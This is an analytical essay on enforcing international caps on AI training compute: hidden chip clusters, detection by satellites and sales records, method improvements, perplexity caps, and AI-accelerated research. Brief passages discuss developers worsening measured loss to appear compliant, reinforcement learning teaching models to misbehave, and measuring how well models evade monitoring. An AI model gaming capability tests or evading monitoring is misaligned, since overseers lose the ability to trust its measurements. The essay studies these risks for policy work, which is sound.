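Developers do a lot of computing outside their largest training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the quarter's spending would have paid for about 70 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, and the rest pays for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning.

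Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, went further than McCandlish in a December 2026 article. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever doing a run above 10^26 FLOP, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. If he is right, a 10^27 FLOP cap on single runs hardly restricts anyone, and even a 10^26 cap might allow most of what people fear.

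A cap on single runs also lets a cheat do its experiments legally, in runs below the cap, and save its hidden chips for the one run that the rules forbid. The research ban in the plan by Scher and colleagues would help to prevent this.

Under a cap on all the computing used for research, as with warheads, the same hidden amount gives a larger relative advantage when the limit is lower. If each side may use 100,000 H100-equivalents and one hides 10,000 more, it has 1.1 times the legal amount. If the limit is 10,000, the same hidden chips give it twice the legal amount. Even the second ratio is far below 126, but the extra chips would let the cheat test more ideas than its rival every day they stayed hidden.

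### How a fixed cluster catches up

Training methods improve much more than old models do. If they improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster that is too small today may be large enough in a few years without more chips.

We can work out how long that takes. Let C be the size of the old run, c the FLOP that the hidden cluster can do in a year, and g the rate at which methods improve, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, or about 1.1 for a factor of three. A cheat that starts at once is stuck with today's methods, while one that waits gets better methods but finishes later. If methods stay fixed during a run, the shortest time in which the cheat can match the old model is:

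T = (1 + ln(gC/c))/g

With a threefold yearly improvement, the best plan is to wait until a run of about eleven months will be enough. If the cluster could already match the old run in less time than that, the best plan is to start immediately, and T is C/c.

The next table applies this to an old run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle column assumes that a research ban slows progress to a third of its historical rate, which makes the yearly factor 1.44. This assumption has some basis in one gut estimate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that progress would slow to about a third if the 500 most important researchers stopped work.

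| Hidden H100-equivalents | No progress | 1.44-fold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 years | 16 years | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 10 years | 4.3 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |

If training methods improve at the historical rate, finding nine-tenths of a cheat's chips delays it by only about two years, compared with about six at the slower rate. Restricting research therefore makes inspection more effective, at least against clusters of up to about 10,000 chips. The restriction hardly matters against 100,000 chips, since the cheat can match the old model in five months with the methods it already has.

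Legal models improve too, provided everyone has access to the new methods. With threefold improvement a year, a run at the 10^24 cap would match the old run of 5 × 10^26 after about 5.7 years. The cheat with 100 chips takes longer than that to match the old run, so it gains almost nothing. The cheat with 10,000 chips has passed the old model by then, and its advantage grows until legal models catch up with the old ones. It reaches the full 126-fold advantage only at that point, nearly six years into the agreement, and not immediately, as the first table seemed to show.

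If only the cheat continues research, the gap keeps growing. A research ban is therefore risky. It slows the cheat if inspectors can enforce it, but if they can't, honest countries lose the improvements that would have helped them keep up. Publishing new methods can instead help the cheat, a problem BackslashN raises about Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in methods on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, and their owners will have benefited from everyone else's research.

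### How fast are methods improving?

The factor of three is a historical average, and progress may now be faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs may explain part of the acceleration. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and expects the pace to rise as AI does more of the research.

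If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could match the old run in about 1.4 years, and a cluster of 100 could match it in about 3.4 years. However, 机器之心 notes that METR saw no comparable acceleration in overall capability scores, so a sevenfold change in the trend for loss doesn't mean that useful ability is improving seven times as fast.

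A larger figure sometimes cited is Epoch AI's estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But this is the cost of using a model to answer questions, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute, such as cheaper chips or lower profit margins. Developers may even spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run.

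The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another. Using 13 instead of 3 in the formula would make hidden clusters look far more dangerous than this evidence justifies.

### Research on 16 chips

Limits on chips might slow improvements in methods by making experiments harder, but early research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on is discouraging. About two-thirds of a sample of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also needed less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments, the level at which monitoring would begin under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. Chip limits alone would therefore have affected only about a third of the sample.

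That fraction may understate their effect, because it gives a minor trick the same weight as a major advance. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, so researchers often have to test it at scale before anyone will risk an expensive run on it. Under the institute's plan, inspectors would compare the code for monitored runs above 10^22 FLOP with a list of approved methods. A cheat could still invent new methods on 16 chips, but it would need hidden chips to test them at scale, which would leave fewer for the final run.

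### Why a fixed cap has to fall

Suppose an agreement aims to keep new models from exceeding today's capabilities. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could exceed the five-year cap in about a week. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more actors can violate an agreement as violations require less compute, and they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

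Lowering the cap also prevents legal models from ever catching up with the old ones. After five years, a one-year run on 10,000 hidden chips would be equivalent to about 60 times the old run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because it would use methods 243 times as efficient. This factor of 60 matters, rather than the run's ratio to the cap (about 30,000), because the honest side would still be using its old models.

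Scher and colleagues start as low as 10^24 FLOP partly because they think setting the threshold too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Many models not far behind the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above the threshold, including gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also expect methods and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run at the threshold would produce a more capable model than it does now. The parties could change the numbers later.

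The limit of 16 unmonitored chips makes more sense against this threshold than against the largest existing runs. If training methods don't improve, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 2,500 years to reach 5 × 10^26. On that assumption, someone who thinks danger begins beyond the second figure will find the limit absurdly strict. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the formula gives about eight years instead of 2,500, though so few chips may not have enough memory to train such a model.

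These reasons mostly concern the fear of an uncontrollable machine. They don't settle whether such a low threshold makes cheating more tempting.

### When the cap is on ability

A capability cap doesn't have to fall as methods improve, but it depends on accurate measurement. If the test understates a model's ability, its developer can exceed the cap by that amount and still appear to comply, just as a state can exceed an arms limit by the size of its hidden stock of weapons.

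In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. One advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

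Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. His figures for four OpenAI models show how much this matters.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
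| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. On the same index, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9, and the company's best internal model in November scored 186.3, a difference of 16.4 points. The perplexity test can therefore miss a larger difference than five months of recent frontier progress. A lower cap wouldn't reduce this error, but it might make it less dangerous, since a model 22 points above GPT-4o is much less alarming than one 22 points above today's best models.

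Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from open-weight models. Among those with equal perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how they end pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious but might struggle with subtler changes. They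 still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve.

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them. That should help, because each company now measures loss on its own private code, so the results aren't comparable.

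Even a perfect test would not prevent open breakout, in which a company openly abandons the cap. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers under a capability cap would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use fully. A company that then abandoned the cap could apply several years of unused improvements at once.

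## How much computing power could be hidden

A cheater starting from nothing with 100 hidden chips can do very little, but one with 100,000 can match the best existing models within months. Whether anyone could hide 100,000 chips depends on how inspectors look for them. Inspectors can search for the buildings that house the chips, which gets harder as the buildings get smaller, or they can use sales records to try to account for every chip.

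### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, start from the principle that inspectors should control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, of these three tasks, only the search for hidden chips becomes intractable as a violation takes less computing power.

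Monitored chips stay manageable because inspectors know where they are. Inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still have doubts, they can have the power cut off. These measures work as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, although a lower threshold covers more owners and costs more to enforce. Older chips without built-in security may be harder to monitor, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether outside measurements could cover every case.

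New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors can track each chip from the factory to the building that will house it, and if tracking fails, governments can stop production. Thieves might still take a few chips in transit, which matters more when a violation needs only a few. But tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and if that changes, the factory should still be larger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors are looking for.

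If inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow after that. But that search has to cover every cluster large enough for a violation, which under a low cap includes very small ones.

### What gives a data centre away

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about a kilowatt of electricity for each H100-equivalent. Nearly all of it turns into heat, and cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image.

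| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | ordinary air-conditioning units | commercial premises of every kind |

A cluster of 10,000 fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling as a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 doesn't need towers, and its chillers would look normal on a hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning it uses.

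The evidence that satellites can find the larger sites comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. There were only four smaller ones, drawing between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest cluster the program can detect could have 4,000 chips or 9,000.

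Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published.

False alarms are a separate problem. A program that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false leads in a region with a million such buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, then checking the flagged sites against other evidence.

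Electricity records could help narrow the list, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need local electricity companies to cooperate, and a cheating government might well prevent that. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could perhaps visit all of the larger ones, but the smaller ones would be much harder to cover, especially since these figures include only buildings already listed as data centres.

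Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment work even for underground sites, but inspectors have to place them nearby, so they are useful only once a site is under suspicion.

All of this, including the well-supported figure of 10,000, assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide, but a government secretly breaking a treaty would try to conceal the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect concealment at the upper end to be difficult. They describe this as an under-investigated question with a wide range of possible answers.

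The figure is also likely to change as chips improve, because satellites detect heat, not computing speed. If new chips do twice as much computing with the same electricity, a 10-megawatt building can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents. A fixed FLOP cap then becomes harder to enforce, even if satellites are as good as before and training methods don't improve.

### Accounting for every chip

Inspectors can use sales records to track chips regardless of what the building housing them looks like. If the records show that a company bought 5,000 chips, inspectors can ask to see all 5,000, whether they are in one hall or fifty containers.

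Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the company, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

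Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very cautious because it treats every missing chip as belonging to one cheat, when many presumably belong to universities and small companies that nobody has counted. But it depends on owners in the records declaring all their chips, or on inspectors noticing if they don't.

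Governments should be able to find more of the chips than outside researchers can, because they can demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records would lead to most of the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the same plan, similarly say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips stayed missing, that would be about 300,000 chips, less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's bound.

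Export controls offer a partial test of these hopes. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. Even 10,000 chips are enough for a cluster of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

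More recent claims are far higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that analysts have tracked up to 1.5 million banned Nvidia chips to China, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. If that is right, export controls that had the American government's full attention let through more chips than Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be missing worldwide.

But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden once they reach China. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country only until the chips cross the border, and a Chinese company can then use them fairly openly. If China had joined an agreement, inspectors could look for them inside the country. It is encouraging that analysts could trace so many. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by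 which restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Investigators can do this kind of tracing without satellite images or access to buildings.

Chips could also report their location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes plans to check the location of Nvidia chips held by cloud companies outside the United States. The checks would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Beijing, but not whether it is in the declared data centre or a nearby warehouse, so inspectors would still have to count the chips in the building.

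### Guesses about a real agreement

Someone who helped write the most detailed published defence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape its controls, but stresses that nobody knows. The guess, which isn't based on a calculation, covers chips that owners hid before the agreement began and chips of other kinds that someone might pool together. The lower end would give a cheat one cluster of the size that satellites can find, and the upper end fifty.

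The other estimate comes from AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Its supplement on covert projects gives a median estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power for secret use, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 0.1% and 1.4%. According to Timewell, Brendan Halstead led this modelling, and the team was still revising the supplements in late September.

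The result depends heavily on three assumptions. First, the Chinese effort starts a year before the deal, so a government that began earlier might hide more. Second, both sides are competent, so the American government carries out the plan's monitoring policies well. Third, the diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it. American officials might still have good reason to be suspicious, so a Chinese government that wanted to avoid even suspicion would have to divert less.

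The percentages are judgements supported by a model, not measurements. Members of the team had different intuitions while writing and say they remain very uncertain. The 98.5% figure for traceable chips is better grounded because it rests on the known concentration of chips in large data centres and on the existence of customer records. However, no government has tried to trace all the chips.

AI 2040's 0.5% figure matters more than its 1.5% figure because one government would hold all of the 0.5% and have a plan for using it. The 1.5% that inspectors can't trace would probably be scattered among many owners in many countries, most of them harmless.

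A percentage also doesn't show how much the world's stock of chips is growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work from the same group, put the stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million by the end of 2027. On that forecast, the stock is roughly 40 million now. AI 2040 assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029.

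| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 0.1% hidden | 0.5% hidden | 1.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (2025) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 140,000 |
| 40 million (late 2026) | 40,000 | 200,000 | 560,000 |
| 100 million (end of 2027) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1.4 million |
| 200 million (start of 2029) | 200,000 | 1 million | 2.8 million |

At today's stock, AI 2040's range of 40,000 to 560,000 overlaps with most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's range. This overlap is mildly reassuring, but the estimates aren't fully independent, because both groups want an international agreement and rely on much the same ideas about monitoring.

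By 2029 the same percentages give numbers several times larger. To limit the hidden amount to 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% of the 2025 stock, but 99.995% of the 2029 stock. An agreement is therefore easier to verify if it is made early, and if it stops chip production. The growth also explains why figures from the same source can look inconsistent. In AI 2040's storyline, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while a median of 1.5 million has also appeared in discussion of the supplement. One of the people behind the plan explained that the larger figure doesn't account for monitors finding the secret project later.

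AI 2040 would let the legal stock of computing power keep growing and would rely on legal projects to stay far ahead of secret ones, so the percentage hidden is still the more useful measure for that plan. Under a fixed cap on training runs, the relevant measure is the absolute amount hidden.

### Many small sites

Even if inspectors can find every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cheater can use more than that in total by splitting a training run between smaller sites. Twenty sites of 1,000 contain 20,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites might miss all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods for training across slow connections to make any threshold harder to maintain.

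Estimating how much computing power could be hidden is mainly an accounting problem. If small clusters can work together, inspectors have to add up all the chips they can't account for, not just estimate the largest single cluster that could escape notice. This also applies to the sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Five sets of 16 could together exceed the plan's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a year, so the agreement has to track who owns the small sets as well as their size.

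Splitting a cluster gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. If each of twenty sites has a 5% chance of discovery, inspectors have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and finding one gives them a reason to look for more. Each site also needs its own power, cooling and technicians.

Ordinary computers add much less to the total. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that combining hundreds of small chips to equal one H100 works badly, because slow connections and limited memory make each chip far less useful than you would expect from its raw speed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis and say someone else should check whether these chips could be used for a violation. If they become usable, customer records for data-centre chips will no longer cover all the chips that could be used for one.

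### People and worn-out chips

Whistleblowers can expose a secret project whatever its buildings look like. Any of the people who buy, install and maintain the chips or design the training run might talk. The risk of exposure rises with the number of people who know. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of 20. The 1% is invented. The real figure would depend on how well governments protect and reward whistleblowers, and on what the cheat does to anyone it catches.

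So this kind of detection also depends partly on size, since smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. But it weakens more slowly than satellite surveillance as projects shrink. A cluster of 100 chips is practically invisible from above, yet the researchers using it may be well known in their field, and colleagues will notice if several of them stop publishing and change jobs at about the same time. A project with few chips and few people is the hardest to find. With 20 people and the same 1% chance, it would still have a 37% chance of staying secret for five years.

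A cheater's hidden computing power would also shrink over time, because chips break and a secret project can't replace them if inspectors control all new production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall for this reason but knows of no good estimate of how quickly. The next table shows how many of 100,000 hidden chips would be left at three assumed failure rates.

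| Chips that fail each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77,000 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 59,000 | 35,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 | 11,000 |

Hidden chips wear out, but better training methods make the surviving ones more useful. If methods improve threefold a year, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail each year to keep the cheat's effective computing power from growing. Even if a research ban held the improvement to 1.44-fold a year, about 31% would have to fail. At that slower rate of improvement, with 10% of the chips failing each year, effective computing power would still grow by about 30% a year. Chip failures can therefore protect an agreement over the long run only if research on training methods nearly stops.

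A cheat could also leave its chips switched off until it needed them, which might reduce wear. But it would gain nothing from them in the meantime, and the people who knew about them would have more time to reveal the secret.

### What each cap would require

Each proposed cap corresponds to a number of hidden chips, again assuming they run at 40% of peak speed. The last column shows the share of today's stock, taken as 40 million H100-equivalents, that inspectors would have to account for to keep the number of missing chips below what a cheat needs for a one-year run.

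| Cap on a training run | H100s needed to pass it in a year | H100s needed to pass it in three months | Share of today's stock to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | about 320 | 99.9998% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | about 3,200 | 99.998% |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 80,000 | about 320,000 | 99.8% |

Eighty chips would fit in one shipping container, while 800 would need a building with as much cooling as a hotel. Satellites should easily detect 80,000 chips in one place if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Hiding that many would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

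None of the estimates guarantees that even 99.8% of chips would be traced. If 98.5% were traced, 600,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from today's stock, several times what a cheater needs to pass 10^27 in a year. But missing chips are dangerous only if one party has enough of them, so a fairer test is AI 2040's median estimate of 0.5% in the hands of one government. That is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10^27 in just under five months. At the bottom of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's range, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years. Only the highest cap might therefore be enforceable by finding the hardware, and only if the low estimates of hidden computing power are right.

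Under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, a capable government could almost certainly hide enough chips for a breach, but a breach isn't necessarily a significant violation. A cheat starting from nothing needs 40,000 H100-equivalents to match the largest old run within a year. That is 500 times what it needs to break a cap of 10^24, and inspectors are much more likely to find that many chips. But 40,000 is still within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out under concealment, and it is the low end of AI 2040's estimate for today's stock.

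The proposals differ in how much they would do to find hidden facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues, with the lowest cap, include satellites, aircraft, electricity records, whistleblowers and interviews. Miotti and colleagues, with a cap of 10^27, include the first three but no human sources. Aguirre, at 10^27, and Al Ramiah and colleagues, at 10^25, include no measures for finding hidden facilities. This is a serious gap in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, because tracking new chips would not find 800 old ones that someone had put aside before the agreement began.

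## Whether a lead from a hidden run would be decisive

A government that hid 200,000 H100-equivalents could break any of the proposed caps within five months, but breaking a cap doesn't give it power over anyone. A lead is decisive only if the other side can neither resist nor catch up. A hidden run can produce such a lead only if it yields a better model than the rival's, and that model brings either further progress or power its owner can use. The lead must also last after it is discovered, and the rival must have no adequate response.

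If each of these four steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about whether hidden runs are a mortal danger.

Getting a better model is probably the easiest step, at least for a country that can hide about 40,000 chips or already has the weights of a leading model. The other three steps are harder to judge.

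### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow if the better model is good at AI research. Its owner would use it to find better training methods, use those to train an even better model, and repeat the process, pulling further ahead each time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of what a better model adds. METR randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task.

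Models are much better at such tasks than at deciding what to work on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and its new results show some abilities still improving exponentially. But when the new tests had models design AI evaluations, which takes judgement, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A secret project would need that kind of judgement because it would have few chips for testing bad ideas.

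The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI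 in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half of it and only methods have sped up, methods must now be improving three times as fast. But better methods come from experiments as well as from researchers' work. If the two matter equally, then:

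pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the pace without more computing power, labour has to grow ninefold. Cotra's best guess is about tenfold, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

Records of everyday work are less dramatic. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This is fast improvement, but the agents still needed human help with more than half the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate the length of tasks AI can reliably complete by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI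 and 41 inside Google. Both kinds of evidence could be right, since an AI that needs frequent help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but a secret project with 20 people can't give its AI as much help as a company with thousands.

### Does each improvement make the next one faster?

The case for a runaway lead assumes that AI will eventually do AI research without people. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, even with the same number of chips. This requires the gains from better AI researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

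Small differences in the strength of this feedback have large effects. If the first doubling in the efficiency of training methods takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over two years. If each takes 120% as long, they take 13 years. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. In the faster case, a country with a head start of a few months could soon be far ahead of everyone, while in the slower case its rivals would have years to respond.

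Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes runaway feedback more likely, but that it could still go either way. A company that doubled its pace mostly through extra labour has disproved the strongest claim about bottlenecks, that labour is nearly useless without a matching increase in experiments. Experiments could still become the limit later. Davidson also says some methods may emerge only in very large training runs. Both possibilities would hurt a secret project more than an open one.

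### Research with a fraction of a percent of the chips

In AI 2040's storyline, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development. The secret Chinese project has about 500,000, or about 1/200 as many as open research. One reader estimated that the project would reach superintelligence around 2044, whereas an open race would have reached it in 2031, only about a year after the pause began. The reader asked why a year's work should take the project more than ten years. One of the people behind the plan gave the project's smaller share of chips as the main reason it moves so slowly.

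Cotra's rule of thumb suggests this figure is plausible. The table shows how long a project running 1/200 as many experiments as open research would take to match a year of its improvements in methods.

| Secret project's research labour, compared with open research | Time to match one year of open research |
|---|---|
| 1/200 | 200 years |
| 1/10 | 45 years |
| the same | 14 years |
| 10 times as much | 4.5 years |

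AI models that do research also need chips, so a project with 1/200 of the chips can run only about 1/200 as many copies. If these copies do most of the labour, the first row is closer to the truth. To reach the last row, the project's AI would have to be enormously better than anyone else's. Having few chips also weakens the feedback loop. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, a project that starts 14 times slower needs more than 30 years for ten doublings.

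The table probably exaggerates the handicap in one way, by comparing the secret project with all open research combined. Competing companies duplicate much of each other's work, so no single company moves as fast as the total suggests.

A secret project can also take methods from open research. The same defender of AI 2040 acknowledged that leaks matter, and said this is partly why the plan tries to make legal AI improve through more computing power instead of better methods. Readers disagreed about how much a small project could do with better methods. One thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing. If the first reader is right, counting chips gives a false sense of security, though it would then be hard for any agreement to prevent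 superintelligence.

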